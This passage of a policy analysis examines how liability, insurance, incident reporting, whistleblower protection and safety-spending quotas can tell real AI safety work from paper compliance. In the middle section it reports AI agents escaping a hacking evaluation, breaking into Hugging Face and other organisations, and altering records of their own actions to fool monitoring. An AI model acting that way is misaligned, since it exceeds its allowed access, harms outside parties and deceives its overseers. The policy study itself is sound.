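Damages influence only developers who expect to pay them, so it also matters when liability is announced. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses legislation that would announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first suitable case. The legislation could also put part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

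### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to insure against harms they couldn't pay for themselves. Weil's framework also includes this requirement. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), he wanted the required coverage to increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the $10 billion developer has to buy cover for the whole $50 billion. An insurer that can observe the developer's care will charge about $1 billion a year if the developer is careless and $500 million if it is careful. The developer saves $500 million in premiums by spending $300 million on care, so it takes care even though it could never have paid the full damages itself. An insurer that can't observe care has to charge the same premium either way, so the developer saves $300 million by being careless. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the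 loss, but that does little to encourage care when the developer can't pay the rest.

Insurance therefore moves the problem of judging care that cannot be observed from the court to the insurer. This could still be an improvement, because an insurer can demand access before it sells a policy, while a court has to reconstruct events afterwards.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines whether insurers reduce harm. Insurance weakens a firm's reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for that. An insurer can inspect the firm, price its risk individually, refuse cover to firms with poor practices, or pay for safety research. Insurers can help most where firms would otherwise take too little care. The paper argues that frontier AI is such a case because developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident,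 and rivals share the benefits of safety research that one company pays for.

Insurers often waste this opportunity. Critics cited in the study describe insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and failed to coordinate. Some encouraged policyholders to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. A law requiring every AI company to buy cover for everyday harms from any insurer could easily repeat these failures. Pressure from customers already gives companies some reason to prevent such harms.

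The study prefers a narrow mandate. A few major developers would have to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and they would do so through a single specialized insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Several features of the design bear on hidden care:

- A single insurer doesn't have to relax its inspections to keep customers from leaving.
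- In a mutual, Anthropic would help to pay for a catastrophe at OpenAI, so it would want someone competent to inspect OpenAI.
- The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they cover. A developer could otherwise meet the requirement while keeping the whole risk to itself.
- The study also favours making developers liable without proof of fault, so that the insurer knows in advance which harms it will have to pay for.

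This is the most promising of the repairs, but a mutual for AI catastrophes would have almost no claims to learn from. Its staff would have to judge safety work directly, with the same science and the same small pool of experts as a government agency. It would also need a lot of money. American nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident under a 1957 law, and their arrangement provides roughly $16 billion, less than a third of the harm in the example. Cristian Trout, who wrote the study, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the conclusion but didn't fund the research.

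Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a more general objection to strict liability, arguing that it could make insuring against injury so much more expensive that the rule hurts the people it is meant to protect. This objection seems more serious for everyday injuries, which people can often insure against more cheaply themselves, than for catastrophes that no household could insure against.

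### Using liability and regulation together

Liability and regulation fail for different reasons, so each can partly compensate for the other. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulation falls short because regulators don't know enough about each firm's risk, and liability falls short because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone.

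Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar conclusion for negligence. They studied firms that don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. Such a firm may take too little care, hoping for a lenient court, or too much, fearing a strict one. A regulator can correct the shortfall by setting a minimum level of care. When liability also applies, that minimum should be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of damages already pushes many firms beyond it.

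Combining minimum requirements with liability suits AI well, since a regulator can enforce only what it can verify. The regulator could require every developer, including those that could never pay for a catastrophe, to protect its model weights and keep records that cannot be altered. Liability would encourage the larger developers to do the safety work that inspectors cannot judge. But the combination fails if meeting the minimum requirements excuses a developer from liability for everything else.

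### Safety documents in court

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a firm was careful, but not as proof. A legislature can go further and create a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. If those conditions mostly concern paperwork, a safe harbour rewards firms for completing the paperwork, whether or not they were careful.

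In the example, suppose that courts detect carelessness 60% of the time. The developer that can pay in full then expects to lose $600 million by being careless, so it spends the $300 million on care. But if $20 million of impressive documents would reduce the chance of detection to 20%, the expected cost of being careless, including the documents, falls to $220 million. The developer therefore buys the documents and skips the care. Under strict liability, the documents would not save it any money.

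California considered a rule of this kind in an early draft of SB 813, which gave developers of certified models a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise, and victims have the least access to the evidence. The version history on CalMatters shows that legislators removed the presumption, along with the certificates, several drafts before the final one. The enacted text makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour, but calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear. Since these audits cover a firm's internal controls, they should carry little weight in deciding whether its model was safe.

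Medical device law treats full FDA approval differently from a more limited review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared for its similarity to existing devices. Such reviews took the FDA about 20 hours on average and weren't mainly about safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked a suit over a device that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours on average. By this reasoning, an AI developer might deserve protection from lawsuits after experts had examined its model thoroughly, but not for publishing a framework that no official had to approve.

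Documents can also help the victim. If Firm A promised two weeks of outside testing before every release and then skipped it, a jury could take the promise as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. Victims of Firm B, which promised testing "as appropriate", would have much weaker evidence. Private lawsuits therefore give developers another reason to draft vaguely, in addition to state penalties. Courts reduce this problem somewhat because they generally don't treat a company's own policy as the legal standard, partly to avoid punishing companies for setting ambitious policies.

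### Who can sue under current law

Victims can't sue a developer simply for breaking California's or New York's framework law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, apart from provisions for whistleblowers. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* says that New York gives them no such right either, and that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. Someone injured by a model would need to bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and could use the developer's framework as evidence.

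The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But this wording appears among the findings and aims, not among the duties that the Attorney General can enforce. A victim's lawyer could quote it, but a court wouldn't have to treat it as a standard. SB 53 also gives developers no safe harbour from injury claims for following their frameworks.

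Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have argued for civil and criminal liability, partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

### Firms that avoid writing things down

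Liability can discourage the honest internal records that safety work depends on. In a case over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind, jurors saw Ford's own crash tests and its estimates of what a safer design would cost. In 1978 they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Such a verdict could lead companies to build safer cars, but it could also lead them to put less in writing.

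The risk that plaintiffs will obtain a breach report can discourage companies from having one written. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give an outside investigator's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods later interviewed more than 60 people who deal with such breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to write a report at all, which left the companies' own security staff with less to learn from.

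An AI developer that suspects its model of deceiving people would also be tempted not to put the suspicion in writing. A memo would help engineers fix the problem, but it would also help a future victim prove that the developer knew. Strict liability weakens this temptation because victims can win compensation without proving what the developer knew. Punitive damages usually depend on knowledge or recklessness, so Weil's proposal could bring the temptation back unless near misses triggered the damages automatically.

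Requiring developers to keep records would help here even if no official could judge the safety work described in them. Automatic logs would preserve what a model did even if staff preferred not to write it down. Courts can also assume that evidence was unfavorable to a party that destroyed it despite a duty to keep it. If a legislature specified which test results a developer must record, and courts treated a missing result as evidence of carelessness, the developer would gain much less by omitting it.

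## Incident reports, whistleblowers and spending quotas as evidence of effort

Records help an official only once there is a reason to read them, such as an accident, an employee's complaint or accounts that don't add up. In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues asked governments to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They also asked AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. None of these measures requires an official to decide whose alignment research is best.

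### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. It can be any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and people die or are injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
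- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last of these covers near misses. The states differ more in their deadlines, which come from the California and Illinois Acts and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
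|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **When the clock starts** | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that one occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **First yearly summary due** | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

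When a reporting deadline starts running could matter more than its length. A developer in California might investigate for weeks and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident. Illinois leaves less room for this because the deadline starts running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident happened. New York lists both starting points without stating which prevails, so a developer could argue for the later one.

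All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. Officials will publish only anonymized totals, and outsiders may learn little from them because there are only about a dozen frontier developers.

### Three disclosures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion. It went to the police and published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data, and found evidence against its own agents three days later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

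Two other disclosures concerned older events. OpenAI's agents had gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Anthropic reported in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, with the earliest breach in April.

| Event | How it came to light | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July** | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after tracing it |
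| **Access to the Medicare portal, June** | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it |
| **Anthropic's breaches, from April** | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | At least three months after the first breach |

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and it seems to have required none of these disclosures. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither the Hugging Face breach nor the breaches by Anthropic's models triggered the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Medicare case probably didn't meet it either, since nobody has reported a death or injury from it.

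New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped, because they apply to the same kinds of incident. If the Medicare case had qualified, OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline whichever day in August it learned of the access. Ordinary data-breach laws have a different weakness. Australia's requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

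Snow's answer on Hugging Face is debatable. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had put great effort into altering records of their own actions, which might count as deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff, and that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe. METR and Redwood published these findings on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke. An official who relies on the developer to decide whether an incident qualifies may have to judge before the best evidence exists.

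### What the Hugging Face breach revealed

The breach exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's safety work that outsiders could hardly have found in its published documents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. As at Target, a conformity audit would probably have missed these weaknesses.

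The developers' frameworks had covered cyberattacks, but mostly those that customers or thieves might use a model to carry out. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needed safeguards before release, and only a Critical model also needed them during development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. OpenAI (2026) says it deliberately left its deployment safeguards off during the test to measure what the models could do without them. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a danger to investigate but set no threshold for them. It would therefore be hard to prove that either company had broken a promise.

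State officials have other ways to investigate. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Axios reports that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. But they knew what to ask about because Hugging Face had caught the intruders and OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

### Firms that find fewer incidents

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents a year and detects 90% of them, while a careless one has 30 and detects 20%. The careful developer reports 9 and the careless one 6. A regulator who penalized developers by the number of reports would punish the safer developer more and give both a reason to monitor less.

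Many hospital incidents can go unreported even when nobody is trying to hide them. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a separate review of Medicare patients' records. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events in which care had harmed a patient. They left out most of the others because they didn't think those events needed to be reported. All the hospitals in the study had reporting systems, so having one was little evidence that staff were reporting most incidents.

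Aviation gets far more reports by protecting the people who file them. American pilots and controllers can report a mistake to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days and the violation was unintentional, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. An AI regulator could copy this for near misses, and punish a developer only for failing to report a near miss that later turns up in its logs. But some careless developers would then escape a fine by confessing.

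Changing the definition would also help. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the enacted law, SB 53, considers it a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI breach (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now agrees that California should do more. It wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

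That wording would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it may be too narrow, because it would exclude a model that hid evidence from its own developer without touching anyone else's systems. A duty to monitor also needs a duty to report, or only the developer will know what the monitoring found. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, according to National Law Review, but a faster deadline does little good if the definition leaves out near misses.

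### Who can safely speak up

Employees can know that safety work is poor without waiting for an accident. Someone on an evaluation team may know that colleagues stopped a test early because the results looked bad, or that the person who signed a risk assessment hadn't read it. Outsiders would see a finished document whether or not the work was done properly. The employee can also tell an investigator which messages and test records to request, which can give a court evidence of what only insiders had observed.

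Theranos, an American company that claimed to run blood tests on a few drops, shows how whistleblowers can help regulators. Laboratories have to prove their accuracy by testing samples sent by outside assessors. Theranos ran these samples on ordinary commercial machines, but tested some patients' blood on its own, much less reliable device. Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, described the problems to federal regulators in 2015. Inspectors then found failings that they considered an immediate danger to patients.

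SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

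These protections have some force. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees can seek damages, court orders and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Critics object that the class of covered employees is too narrow. An engineer who trains models may notice that a model has learned to hide its reasoning, but may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. A developer could shrink the class further by giving that responsibility to a few people. The definition also doesn't mention contractors, whereas SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

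Other Californian law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute. But poor alignment research usually doesn't violate SB 53, so the engineer might not be protected for reporting a dangerous model, even though reporting a missing document would be covered. Illinois offers broader protection. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, covered employees get protections like California's, and the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law protects workers who report such dangers, including former employees and many independent contractors. California may therefore protect fewer people who report dangers than New York does, despite having a whistleblower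 rule specific to AI.

Even covered employees might hesitate, because they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the Act's high threshold for catastrophic risk. Someone who knows only that an evaluation was sloppy may be unsure whether that qualifies. The Act also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

Developers can also use employees' shares to discourage them from speaking out. In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but an employee with valuable shares still has a financial reason to keep quiet.

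### Evidence from corporate fraud

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. A 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar pattern. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its sample, and more than half of those tips came from employees, while external audits exposed 3%. Both studies cover only frauds that were discovered, so neither can show what share of all fraud insiders reveal.

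Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their employees can often use the law. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees had revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds and only 14% of the others. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Without a reward, employees can lose more than they gain by speaking up, since 82% of those the researchers could identify said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

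California offers whistleblowers no reward, and its penalties are too small to fund an attractive one. A 30 per cent share of the $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, about a year's base salary for a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. A legislature that wanted to pay whistleblowers would need larger fines or a separate fund.

Rewards also attract weak claims. The Justice Department has historically joined only about a quarter of the suits that whistleblowers file under the False Claims Act. It sometimes declines good cases, but investigators still have to read every claim. Because alignment researchers disagree about which work is useful, an employee who favours interpretability might also sincerely report a company for spending its money on testing. Officials could ask for facts they can check, such as who cancelled a test and when, and set aside complaints about research strategy.

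### Spending a third of the budget on safety

Bengio and his colleagues published their call in final form in *Science* in May 2024. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. A quota looks easy to enforce, because accountants already check what companies spend. If a developer spends $S$ on safety and $C$ on all other AI research, it must satisfy

$$\frac{S}{S + C} \ge \frac{1}{3}, \quad \text{or} \quad S \ge \frac{C}{2}$$

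Every extra $2 spent on other research would therefore require another $1 of safety spending. An honestly applied quota would make more capable models more expensive to develop, and might slow that work even if the safety money achieved little. Supporters may see this as an advantage.

The quota would still measure the cost of research instead of its quality. A developer that paid twice as much as necessary for a useless experiment would get twice the credit, and one that found a cheaper way to do good research would get less. There may also be too few people who know how to use the money.

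A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as safety. Training chatbots on human ratings began partly as alignment research, and it also made them much better products. Suppose a developer with a $9 billion research budget must spend $3 billion on safety to meet the quota, but spends only $500 million on work that everyone would call safety. It could find the other $2.5 billion without doing any more safety work by reclassifying the training that makes its models follow instructions, the filters that protect its brand, and ordinary computer security, and it could defend each of these choices.

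OpenAI's experience shows that even a voluntary quota can be hard to check. In July 2023 it promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had not published a schedule or a total, so outsiders could not have measured the shortfall themselves.

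### How much do firms relabel?

Tax breaks for research give the best evidence on relabelling. China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying firms whose research spending exceeded 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, depending on the firm's size. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu (2021) found in tax records that many firms reported just enough research spending to qualify. Firms' administrative costs dropped suddenly at the same thresholds, which suggests that they had reported office expenses as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

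Britain's tax authority checked a random sample of claims for research tax relief and estimated that error and fraud made up 16.7% of the relief's cost in 2020–21. The rate was 24.4% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.6% in the one used mainly by large companies. Large companies may keep better accounts, or may have had less to gain because their scheme was less generous.

If a developer reported exactly a third of its budget as safety work and relabelled 24.2% of that amount, it would be spending about 25% on safety. That would still be a big increase for most companies, so relabelling alone doesn't make a quota worthless. But AI developers would probably relabel more than the Chinese figure suggests. Tax officials have decades of practice in separating research from administration, and administrative costs such as office rent are easy to distinguish from experiments.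 Safety research is harder to separate from other AI research because both use the same staff, chips and methods.

A regulator could use the economists' technique and check whether other research costs fall when reported safety spending rises. It could also count only narrow items, such as computing time reserved for outside evaluators. Either would make relabelling harder, although a narrow list would push money towards the listed items.

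### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Whistleblowers' reports are probably better than incident reports or spending quotas at separating real effort from show, because insiders can describe the quality of the work before anything goes wrong. Incident reports are often easier to verify, but they come after something has gone wrong and may reflect bad luck or good monitoring. Reported spending is the weakest evidence. If 99% of developers doing sound safety work and 95% of those doing it for show reported a third of their budgets as safety spending, an official would learn almost nothing from a developer meeting the quota.

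Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers do hollow safety work, and that in a given year an insider complains at 30% of those developers and at 5% of the sound ones. A regulator relying on these complaints would miss 70% of the hollow developers that year and wrongly suspect 5% of the sound ones.

| | Complaints at hollow developers | Complaints at sound developers | Chance that work is hollow after a complaint | Chance that work is hollow after silence |
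|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak protection, no reward** | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| **Broad protection and a reward** | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

With weak whistleblower protection, a complaint is strong evidence of hollow work, but silence lowers the chance of it only from 50% to 42%. Broader protection and a reward make each complaint slightly less reliable and silence more informative. With ten developers, the regulator would open about four investigations a year instead of two. Roughly one of the four would target a company that had done nothing wrong, but the regulator would learn of three of the five hollow programmes instead of one or two.

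## Whether a mandate met only on paper is worse than none

A mandate that developers meet only on paper can do harm even if they would have been no more careful without it. Customers may do less checking of their own, courts may accept documents as proof of care, and developers may divert effort from research to compliance. But a policy that starts on paper can gradually be put into practice, and legislators can build on a weak law.

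### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a rule can make a product less safe even if everyone obeys it. Their model has a regulator and two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In their simplest example, events happen in this order:

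1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology to safety level $\beta_0$, at a cost of $\beta_0^2$.
4. The specialist raises it to $\beta_1$, at a cost of $(\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$.
5. The product earns revenue equal to $\beta_1$, which the firms share.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

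Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, the product's safety is 0.5, and each earns $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. Now suppose the regulator requires a level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. Although the firms together already exceed this level, the rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it adds nothing and earns 0.245. The specialist does all the work for a profit of about 0.005, which is still better than walking away.

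Other minimums, worked out from the same formulas with an equal split, give these results:

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

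The worst rule is one just strict enough for the generalist to rely on. A minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. At 0.30, the generalist would lose too much revenue by adding nothing, so it does not rely on the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist backfires however they split it.

In the bottom row, stronger rules on both firms reverse the result. Safety doubles, and each firm earns 0.25, more than without a rule. The firms couldn't reach this outcome by promising, but a rule that binds both lets each rely on the other. Without the rule, if the generalist added 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125.

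"Weak" here means undemanding, not unverifiable, because the model assumes strict penalties for any breach. If everyone knew that nobody enforced the rule, the generalist couldn't rely on the specialist to comply, and nothing would change. The worst case, which the model doesn't cover, is that the generalist believes the specialist must reach 0.49 and adds nothing, but the specialist complies only on paper. The specialist would then add its usual 0.25, leaving the product half as safe as it was without the rule.

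American framework laws and the EU's Code of Practice regulate the generalist, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. In this example, a minimum that applies only to the generalist can't reduce safety, because the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives.

### A model that assumes the audit works

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) is more reassuring about weak rules. It models a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider invests in safety and then negotiates its fees, after which each firm can add its own safety training. In this setting, a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers total safety investment, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

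Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper simplifying costs and not directly modeling competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiation probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge more for a safer model, whereas the firms in the backfiring model fix their shares before investing.

In Tsoy's model, each firm wants a certain level of safety and adds whatever the provider doesn't supply. If a travel agency wants 100 units of safety for its chatbot and the provider supplies 40, the agency adds 60. If a regulator makes the provider supply 70, the agency adds only 30, and the total is still 100. Only a required minimum above 100 would make the chatbot safer.

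But this model assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and large enough fines. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. Suppose instead that the provider delivers only a share $s$ of the 30 extra units, and the agency believes that it delivered a share $\tau$. The agency then adds $60 - 30\tau$, and the total is

$$100 + 30(s - \tau)$$

The mandate reduces safety only when customers believe in more improvement than the provider delivers. Safety falls to 70 if the provider delivers no improvement and the agency believes it delivered all of it, but rises to 110 if the provider delivers a third of the improvement and the agency believes it delivered none.

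### False assurance

People seem to trust formal policies too readily. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes experiments in which Cheryl Kaiser and others showed people descriptions of imaginary companies. White and male participants judged a company fairer to minorities and women if it had diversity programmes, even when the description showed that it had treated those groups badly.

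Privacy policies have a similar effect. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. A company may state in its policy that it sells the information.

Some customers will learn not to trust a provider's documents, as a travel agency soon would if its chatbot kept giving bad legal advice. But catastrophes are too rare to correct people's beliefs this way, so false assurance about them could last for years. Even an official certificate can mislead people. Heartland held one while attackers were already in its network.

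Officials may relax too, particularly if they have to defend the system they run. Yew and Judge (2025) warn in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that government safety institutes could end up persuading the public that companies' own arrangements are sufficient. They cite reporting that Britain's AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. Even when this secrecy is justified, outsiders learn only that a test took place.

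### When courts accept a procedure as proof

American employment law offers the best evidence on what judges do with paper compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left much of what employers had to do to comply unclear. In response, employers created anti-discrimination policies, special offices and complaint procedures, none of which the Act specifically required. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* that grievance procedures for non-union employees grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983.

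Many of these procedures impressed judges even though they did little to prevent discrimination. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It counted a judge as deferring to a procedure if the judge treated its existence as evidence against discrimination without properly examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over time, rising in district courts from between 20% and 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999.

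In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to complain first to that supervisor and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study who won. After allowing for other features of the case, they found that the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds for each procedure the judge deferred to without examining it. That would reduce an even chance to about one in four. The odds fell by about 70% when the judge examined a procedure and found it adequate, so an unexamined procedure helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate.

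Judges may sometimes have mentioned a procedure to justify a decision they had already made, and written opinions can't rule this out. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Either way, employers had reason to keep ineffective procedures, since the published decisions suggested that such procedures would protect them.

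Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. The quality of alignment work is at least as hard to observe. A court might therefore treat a developer's framework, audit and safety committee as evidence of care without asking what the committee did. Judges were also more likely to defer when the person suing had little clout, so deference would probably hurt an injured individual more than California's Attorney General.

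Courts can check whether an organization follows its own policies. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the employer had often ignored the rule for men, and ruled for her. A court could examine a developer's safety committee in the same way, although it would need experts to judge the committee's technical decisions.

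### Safety tools as an argument against regulation

Companies can also use safety work to resist stronger laws. Yew and Judge distinguish technologies that help a company avoid an existing rule from those that help it influence future ones. In an example of avoidance, Google told the European Commission in 2021 that privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices, would make it hard to give officials direct access to datasets. The technique may protect users, but it also keeps the regulator from seeing the data.

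Evaluations can influence future rules. Anthropic's safety policy describes its tests as providing "strong evidence" of what a model can do. Yet in 2024 Anthropic argued that the science of evaluation was so new that California shouldn't "legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that claims like these support each other, because calling the tests rigorous makes voluntary commitments look sufficient, while calling the science immature gives a reason to fund more research and delay binding rules.

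Both claims can be true, because tests measure some abilities much better than others. Yew and Judge don't argue that the technologies are ineffective, and they offer little evidence that evaluations have stopped a law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which doesn't fit the view that developers simply resist regulation. But a law that developers can satisfy on paper gives them one more argument against the next law, since they can truthfully say they already comply.

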